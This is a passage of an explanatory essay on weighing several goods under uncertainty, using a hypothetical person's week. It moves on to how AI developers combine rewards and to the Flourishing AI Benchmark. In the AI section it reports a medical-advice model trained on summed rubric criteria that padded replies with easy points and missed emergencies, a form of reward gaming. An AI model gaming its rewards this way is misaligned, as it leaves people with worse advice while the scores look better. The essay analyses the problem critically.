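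This protection can fail if one good becomes much easier to obtain, as can limits on a proxy's exchange rates. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a limit on regret for one set of options does not generally hold for another. If a better teacher tripled the yield of Ruth's practice, the even split's greatest regret would rise from 1 to 7, and she would give up her friends under both rules.

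### Bargaining between the views

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, explore the idea of choosing whatever advocates of the rival theories would agree on if they had to negotiate. They use a solution that the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining between people. Suppose Ruth has credence p that music's weight is 0.6 and otherwise thinks it is 0.4. Let u₁ and u₂ be a week's scores under the two weights, and d₁ and d₂ the scores if the negotiations fail. The solution is the week that maximises

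(u₁ − d₁)^p × (u₂ − d₂)^(1 − p).

Suppose failure would leave each advocate with a score of 4, the lowest score any ten-hour week can get by that advocate's own weights. If Ruth spends x hours on music, the two advocates gain 0.2x and 0.2(10 − x), and the expression is highest when x is 10p. If she has 60 percent credence in the higher weight, she should spend six hours on music and four with friends.

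This rule produces a mix because maximising the product is the same as maximising the average logarithm of the gains. The logarithm is concave, so a gain counts for more if it goes to the advocate who has gained less so far. The rule also needs no common scale, because doubling all of one advocate's scores multiplies the product by the same number for every week, and the same week still has the largest product.

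However, the answer depends on what would happen if the negotiations failed, and no fact settles that, because the advocates are imaginary. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several possibilities, including doing nothing. If failure meant an idle week that scored 0 for both advocates, Ruth would get seven and a half hours of music at 55 percent credence in the higher weight, and already ten at 60 percent.

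Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a more serious objection. When all the theories are linear, the rule treats dividing the resources and tossing a weighted coin to decide which option gets them all as equally good. For Ruth, a 60 percent chance of ten hours of music and a 40 percent chance of ten hours with friends is as good as six hours of music and four with friends, since both advocates get the same average score. Yet people who want to split their resources would seldom be just as happy to toss a coin. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suspect that either these people do not hold linear views or splitting is not better.

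The objection applies equally to maximin and minimax regret if we use average scores, because a fair coin toss between all music and all friendship averages 5 at every weight. None of these rules treats variety within a life as good for the person living it. They protect Ruth against favouring the wrong good, which a coin toss does equally well on average.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. Their published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves the question open.

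### Shares in proportion to credence

Kaczmarek and colleagues start from the intuition that Jane should give 60 percent of her money to deworming and 40 percent to soup kitchens. They note that some philanthropists already do something similar, such as Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that spreads its money across different "worldviews". They describe a "moral marketplace" in which each theory's advocate owns a share of the resources equal to the decision maker's credence in that theory. Advocates may spend their shares as they like or make deals that benefit everyone involved. If no deal is possible, the result is a proportional split.

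The table shows how many hours of music each rule gives Ruth if she is sure that music's weight is either 0.4 or 0.6.

| Rule | 50% credence in 0.6 | 55% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | any number | 10 | 10 |
| Maximin or minimax regret | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bargaining, if failure means each advocate's worst ten-hour week | 5 | 5.5 | 9 |
| Bargaining, if failure means an idle week | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
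| Proportional shares | 5 | 5.5 | 9 |

Proportional division ignores how much is at stake. If Ruth has 60 percent credence in one view, she gets six hours of music whether music's weight on that view is 0.51 or 0.99. Kaczmarek and colleagues would answer that comparing stakes across theories requires a common scale, which may not exist. Ruth's best week changed when we rescaled her weights, which gives their answer some support.

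Splitting can also be the worst choice by everyone's standards. In one of Kaczmarek and colleagues' cases, ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another, and a flood is coming. There are enough bricks to protect one shaft, and dividing them between the two would kill every animal. Leaving both shafts open would save six giraffes and twelve canaries. The decision maker is evenly torn between a view on which all the animals count equally and one on which a canary counts for a quarter of a giraffe. Tossing a coin to choose a shaft would score 15 on average on the first view and 7.5 on the second. Leaving both open scores 18 and 9, so the two advocates would agree to it. (Kaczmarek and colleagues give 16 and 8, which do not match the numbers of animals.)

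When no such deal is available and the options cannot be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest either holding a lottery or choosing the option most likely to win one. Either way, someone who must choose between a musical career in one city and a life among friends in another ends up at one extreme rather than with a mix.

Bargaining also gives different answers depending on how many decisions the advocates negotiate at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who is evenly torn between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. If the advocates negotiate each decision separately, they toss a coin for each. If they negotiate both together, the common-sense advocate decides whether to kill and the utilitarian decides where to donate,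 because each gets the decision they care about more.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any choice between these descriptions is arbitrary, unless one plans a whole life at once. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the advocates should negotiate over all the plans the person can decide on now. This principle is reasonable, but it makes the right mix depend on the planner's abilities. An adviser who could plan the next ten years of Ruth's life might choose a different mix from Ruth, who plans a week at a time.

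### Doubt about the structure

If Ruth would much rather split her week between music and friendship than toss a coin to decide which gets the whole week, she probably isn't sure that her welfare is a weighted sum of the two. Suppose she thinks it is either a sum with weights of 0.6 on music and 0.4 on friendship, or the geometric mean of the two. The table shows what share of the best attainable score she loses in each case.

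| Hours of music | Loss if the weighted sum is correct | Loss if the geometric mean is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 3% | 40% |
| 7 | 10% | 8% |
| 5 | 17% | 0% |

With an even split, Ruth loses at most a sixth of what she could have, while with an all-music week she may lose everything. This is a better argument for a mix than doubt about the weights, because it rests on a real possibility that a friendless life would be terrible. It favours a little over seven hours of music rather than an even split, because that keeps her largest possible loss to just under 10 percent, the lowest of any mix.

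Averaging now produces a mix as well, since the average of a straight line and a concave curve is concave. The mix depends on Ruth's credence in the geometric mean. Even a slight credence means she should spend some time with her friends, but the time is short unless her credence is substantial. She should spend about four hours a week with them at 50 percent credence, 38 minutes at 10 percent, and 23 seconds at 1 percent.

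These figures assume that both structures measure welfare in the same units, with an even week scoring 5 on each, but we need not accept that. The product rule ranks lives exactly as the geometric mean does but gives the even week 25. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also discuss putting theories on a common scale by giving their scores the same spread, for example by making each theory's scores run from 0 to 1 over the available options. The table shows how confident Ruth must be in the geometric mean's ranking for the even split to have a higher average score than the all-music week.

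| Common scale | Credence needed |
|---|---|
| Scores from the product rule | 4% |
| 0 to 1 over all possible weeks, including an idle one | 14% |
| Scores from the geometric mean | 17% |
| 0 to 1 over all ten-hour weeks | 33% |
| 0 to 1 over the weeks that no other week beats on both structures | 50% |

Including an idle week, which nobody would choose, lowers the required credence from 33 percent to 14 percent. To avoid this effect, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only over options that no alternative beats. For Ruth, these are the weeks with between five and ten hours of music. Over that range, the choice between the two weeks matters equally on both structures, so she should go with the structure she thinks is more likely. Her doubts about structure therefore favour some mix on any of these scales, but she cannot use them to decide how much friendship to include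 until she has a reason to prefer one scale.

The marketplace needs no common scale, but it gives an odd result here. Suppose Ruth has 80 percent credence in the geometric mean, so its advocate controls eight hours and the advocate of the weighted sum controls two. The second advocate spends both hours on music. The first, knowing this, spends three hours on music and five on friendship. Ruth ends up with five hours of each, just as she would if she were certain of the geometric mean. The advocate of the weighted sum affects the outcome only if it controls more than five hours.

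Specialising can also be productive enough to reverse the argument. With increasing returns, where t hours produce t²/10 units as before, the even split loses 58 percent of the best attainable score if the weighted sum is correct, instead of 17 percent. If the alternative is the geometric mean, she would need 58 percent credence in it to prefer the even split to all music. In the original dispute over weights, the even week would score 2.5 for certain, and a week spent on either good alone would score at least 4. Maximin and minimax regret would then both favour specialising and rank the two extremes equally.

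## Training and testing AI systems to keep a mix

Developers of AI systems also have to choose exchange rates without being sure of the right ones. They often train a language model by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to a prompt, a scoring system gives each reply a number called a reward, and training makes replies with higher rewards more likely. Developers who want replies to be both helpful and harmless have two rewards for each reply and must combine them into one. They usually take a weighted sum, which *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls the "dominant practical workaround".

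These rewards measure properties of a reply rather than welfare goods, but the same arithmetic applies. Under a weighted sum, a high score for helpfulness can offset a low score for harmlessness.

### A concave function for each reward

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give each reward diminishing returns before adding. Their rewards come from people's choices between pairs of replies. If one reply's reward is z higher than another's, people should prefer it with probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Wang and colleagues choose a reference reply that counts as good enough and replace each reward r with

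ln σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reward of the reference. This is the logarithm of the probability that people would prefer the reply to the reference.

The table works through their example of two replies judged on two properties, with raw rewards measured from the reference.

| Reply | Chance of beating the reference on each property | Sum of raw rewards | Sum of transformed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
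| Even | 90% and 90% | 4.39 | −0.21 |
| Lopsided | 45% and 99% | 4.39 | −0.81 |

The raw sums are equal, so training on them would favour neither reply. Training on the transformed rewards, with a standard setting, multiplies the odds of the even reply over the lopsided one by about 1.8.

Under the transformation, the marginal value of raw reward equals the chance that people would still prefer the reference. For the lopsided reply, this is 0.55 on the weak property and 0.01 on the strong one, so a small improvement on the weak property raises the total 55 times as much as an equal improvement on the strong one. Each transformed reward is also at most zero, so however much the lopsided reply improved on its strong property, its total could not exceed −0.80 and the even reply would still score higher. But the curve is almost straight far below the reference, so for replies that are bad on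 both properties, the rule is close to adding up the raw rewards.

If people judge the two properties independently, the sum of these logarithms ranks replies by their chance of being good enough in both respects. That chance is 81 percent for the even reply and 45 percent for the lopsided one.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small Google model, using data on helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared it with the best of nine weighted sums, each using different weights. A reply counted as a success if it scored above the original model's median on both properties, and the transformed rewards produced more successes. The transformed rewards also did better when the researchers skipped the training and picked the highest-scoring of up to 191 replies, which suggests that the combining rule was responsible. But this measure of success gives no extra credit for a very high score on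 one property, so it suits a rule designed to limit that credit.

The method also requires choosing exchange rates. A lower reference for helpfulness makes that reward level off sooner, so training concentrates on harmlessness. The references therefore set the trade-off, as weights do in a sum.

### Extra weight on the worst-served goal

The minimum rule is stricter, since only the worst-served goal counts. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2023) proposed a less extreme version, called soft maximin, for decisions with several objectives. Formulas for softening the rule vary. With equal weights, the one in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) ranks options in the same way as

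S = −m ln(½e^(−x/m) + ½e^(−y/m)),

where x and y are the scores on two goals and m controls the softness. The table applies it to an option that scores 9 on one goal and 2 on the other, and to one that scores 5 on both.

| m | Score of (9, 2) | Score of (5, 5) | Value of a small gain on the weaker goal of (9, 2), relative to the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 2 | 5 | only the weaker goal counts |
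| 1 | 2.69 | 5 | about 1,100 times |
| 10 | 4.90 | 5 | 2 times |
| 100 | 5.44 | 5 | 1.07 times |
| infinite | 5.5 | 5 | the same |

The formula ranks the even option first unless m is above about 12. For any m above zero, it gives the same ranking as the sum of −e^(−x/m) and −e^(−y/m), so this kind of soft maximin is an additive view with diminishing returns. The exchange rate between the goals depends on the gap between their scores, so the units matter. If both goals were scored out of 100 instead of 10, the same m would make the rule far harsher on uneven options.

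*MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses the hard minimum, judging each reply by the lower of two scores. For each turn of a conversation, a language model writes eight replies, and a second model scores each one for practical help and for warmth. The first model is then trained to prefer the reply whose lower score is highest over the one whose lower score is lowest. In tests on emotional-support conversations, the average lower score rose from 0.37 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average gap between the two scores fell from 0.26 to 0.16.

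The trained model was compared with one trained to imitate human supporters, but not with one trained in the same way on a weighted sum of the two scores. Both scores rose, so training on a sum might have achieved much of the same improvement. The same language model supplied the scores for both training and testing. In simulated ten-turn conversations, the trained model's weaker score averaged 0.29, slightly below the original model's 0.32 before any of this training.

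It is also doubtful that every reply should be balanced, because a conversation can be balanced overall even when its individual replies are not, like Ruth's alternating weeks. Suppose a supporter first listens, scoring 0.9 for warmth and 0.1 for help, and then gives advice, with the scores reversed. The conversation averages 0.5 on both. But if each reply is judged by the lower of its two scores, both replies get only 0.1, and two replies that scored 0.4 on both counts would beat them.

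### Weights that don't work as intended

Developers now have many ways to combine rewards. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists fixed weights, weights that change during training, and rules based on the worst-served goal, among others. Several papers from 2026 find that even a simple weighted sum may not reward each goal as much as its weight suggests.

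Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe a flaw in a popular training method that compares each reply with others to the same prompt. The method adds up a reply's rewards, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two replies face two pass-or-fail tests. If one reply passes one test and the other passes none, their adjusted scores are 0.71 and −0.71. If the first reply passes both tests, the scores are the same, so it gets no credit for the second pass. Liu and colleagues instead adjust each reward separately before adding them, which gives 1.41 and −1.41 in the second case.

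They also found that when one goal is much easier than another, a model often pursues the easy one however the goals are weighted. To address this, they count the easy reward only once the hard one has reached a threshold. Their experiments used goals such as correct answers, short answers and proper formatting.

Equal weights may not give equal influence either. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, study rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. If meeting one criterion typically raises the checker's score by 30 points and meeting another raises it by 10, the first counts three times as much in the total. Rescaling the scores to remove this difference made the rankings less accurate. On one dataset, the share of groups of replies ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75 to 70 percent, partly because rescaling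 magnified errors in the scores. Limiting how much any one criterion could contribute worked better.

The clearest evidence that the combining rule matters comes from work on medical advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes models trained on a weighted sum of criteria and reports their results on the same kind of criteria ("coverage") and on separate criteria written by physicians ("appropriateness"). The table gives the results for the smaller of two models.

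| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria in groups | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When a model is trained on the sum of its scores, a reminder to drink water can add as much to the total as the correct decision to call an ambulance, and it is much easier to produce. When asked about a baby with a fever, the model trained this way wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for the case.

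In the last row, a reply earns a group's reward only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care, so the criteria within a group are complements. If a group has three criteria and the model meets each of the first two 90 percent of the time, independently, then reliably meeting the third is worth 81 percent of the group's reward. If the model meets each of the first two only 20 percent of the time, reliably meeting the third is worth 4 percent. This discourages padding, but it also gives a weak model little reward for early improvements.

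Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the combining rule explains part of the damage but perhaps not all of it. Even the full method left the model well below its untrained level. The damage did not appear in every field. When two other language models compared answers without seeing any criteria, both preferred the untrained model in medicine but almost always preferred the model trained on the sum in writing. This may be because a vivid story can make up for a clumsy sentence, while good advice about fluids cannot make up for a missed emergency.

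*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets minimum requirements for reward. A reply gets no reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. If it clears those minimums, its scores on the criteria are added together.

### Two goals over a hundred steps

A model can lose a mix of goals during training. It may also abandon the mix even when its instructions describe diminishing returns and it can see its progress on each goal. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this in *BioBlue* with two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in ten runs of 100 steps on each task. In one task, the model could collect up to ten units per step, divided as it liked between two goals. Each goal had its own reward, and the model was told that the reward for further units fell as its total for that goal grew.

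In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with 110 units of the first goal and 120 of the second. It divided its first few steps fairly evenly, then gave the first goal more and more. From the eleventh step to the last, it put all ten units into the first goal, and it finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Under the task's logarithmic reward, this run scored about 254 points. An even split would have scored about 337, before any penalties for imbalance. By the end, another unit of the neglected goal would have added about seven times as much reward as another unit of the favoured one.

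A hint that balancing was beneficial improved performance but did not prevent such failures. With the hint, one run by GPT-4o mini ended at 125 and 1,105, and one by Claude 3.5 Haiku ended at 659 and 571. In another task, the models had to keep two quantities close to a target of 100. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed this at first, but then consumed larger and larger amounts of one quantity and finished 10,978 units above the target. Both models mostly succeeded when they had only one quantity to control.

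Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations. A model may start to copy its own recent actions instead of following the instructions, which fits a run in which the model repeated one action ninety times. It may fall back on maximising when it is unsure, or its internal state may drift during a long, repetitive task. Training on linear sums of rewards may also have taught it to treat goals as perfect substitutes. Under a plain sum with equal weights, the lopsided run would not have been a mistake. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest training models on concave rewards, but in this experiment they only showed such rewards to models that others had already trained.

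The results show that these failures happen but not how often, because the paper prints excerpts chosen to illustrate them and gives no overall scores. The February 2026 revision still covers the same two models, which are now several generations old, so it is weak evidence about current ones. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also plan a test with complements, and give left and right shoes as an example.

### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

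*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which is meant to score the advice that AI systems give about life as a whole. The technology company Gloo led the project. The benchmark covers character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Not all of these are welfare goods, since Hilliard and colleagues treat financial stability as a support for the rest.

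The original version of the benchmark had 1,229 questions, more than three-quarters of them with fixed correct answers. Language models acting as experts judge the replies to the others, such as how to handle a personal dilemma. Each dimension has three scores: one for the fixed-answer questions, one for advice on that dimension, and one for how well advice on other subjects serves it. The benchmark takes the geometric mean of these three scores for each dimension, then the geometric mean of the seven results.

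Of the first 28 models, OpenAI's o3 did best, with 72 out of 100. It scored 88 for finances but only 43 for faith. Ten more points for faith would have added about 2.2 to its total, and ten more for finances about 1.1. But the penalty for imbalance is mild, since ordinary averages at both stages would have given o3 about 74.

The formula also leaves two large gaps. First, the benchmark takes the arithmetic mean of the scores within each dimension before it takes any geometric mean. Nine replies that score 90 and a harmful one that scores 0 therefore average 81, the same as ten replies that each score 81. Second, a judge scores a reply to a question from another dimension only if the reply is relevant to the judge's own. Suppose Ruth asks how to get better at the piano, and a model advises her to practise for all ten of her free hours without mentioning her friends. If the relationships judge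 rates the reply as irrelevant, the neglect of her friends does not lower the model's score.

Later scores are hard to compare with the first ones. In Gloo's *Flourishing AI Insights Report* (2025), which used 807 questions, o3 scored 84, twelve points above its first score, which suggests that the test had changed. The average for faith was 79, up from 35 among the models tested in July. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) covers 36 models, the best of which scored 83 or 84. Character had the lowest average, at 70.

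Gloo also retested five models whose general scores it had published six months earlier. Three kept their scores and two lost four points each. One of the two, GPT-5.1, fell from 83 to 37 percent accuracy on the fixed-answer questions about character. Under the benchmark's formula, that drop alone would lower its overall score from 83 to about 80, and its new score was 79. Gloo adds that the judging models may also change over time. Gaps of a few points between models are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

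*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) presents a second version of the benchmark, which judges replies by Christian standards. In June 2026 the average faith score was 80 on the general version and 50 on the Christian one. Using a geometric mean changed o3's total by about two points, so the standard for a good answer can affect scores far more than the method of combining the dimensions.

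### Balanced answers and balanced lives

Even a perfect score would only show that a model gives good answers about every part of life. Using the model could still make a person's life less balanced. Ruth might get excellent advice about both music and friendship, but enjoy the conversations so much that she sees her friends less. An assistant that could only do her paperwork might give her two more hours a week to spend with them.

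To measure such effects, researchers could randomly assign people to different assistants, or to none, and track several parts of their lives for months. They could use questions from the Global Flourishing Study, which follows about 200,000 people in 22 countries and asks about their happiness, health, relationships and finances. Hilliard and colleagues drew most of their dimensions from the research behind that study.

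Such a trial would have to measure how the goods combine within each life, because averages for each good can hide a loss of balance. Suppose two people each have four units of friendship and four of music. After a year with an assistant, one has seven of friendship and one of music, and the other has the reverse. The average for each good is still four, so a study that reported the goods separately would find no effect. On the linear view with equal weights, each person's welfare is indeed unchanged, but under the product rule it has fallen from 16 to 7.
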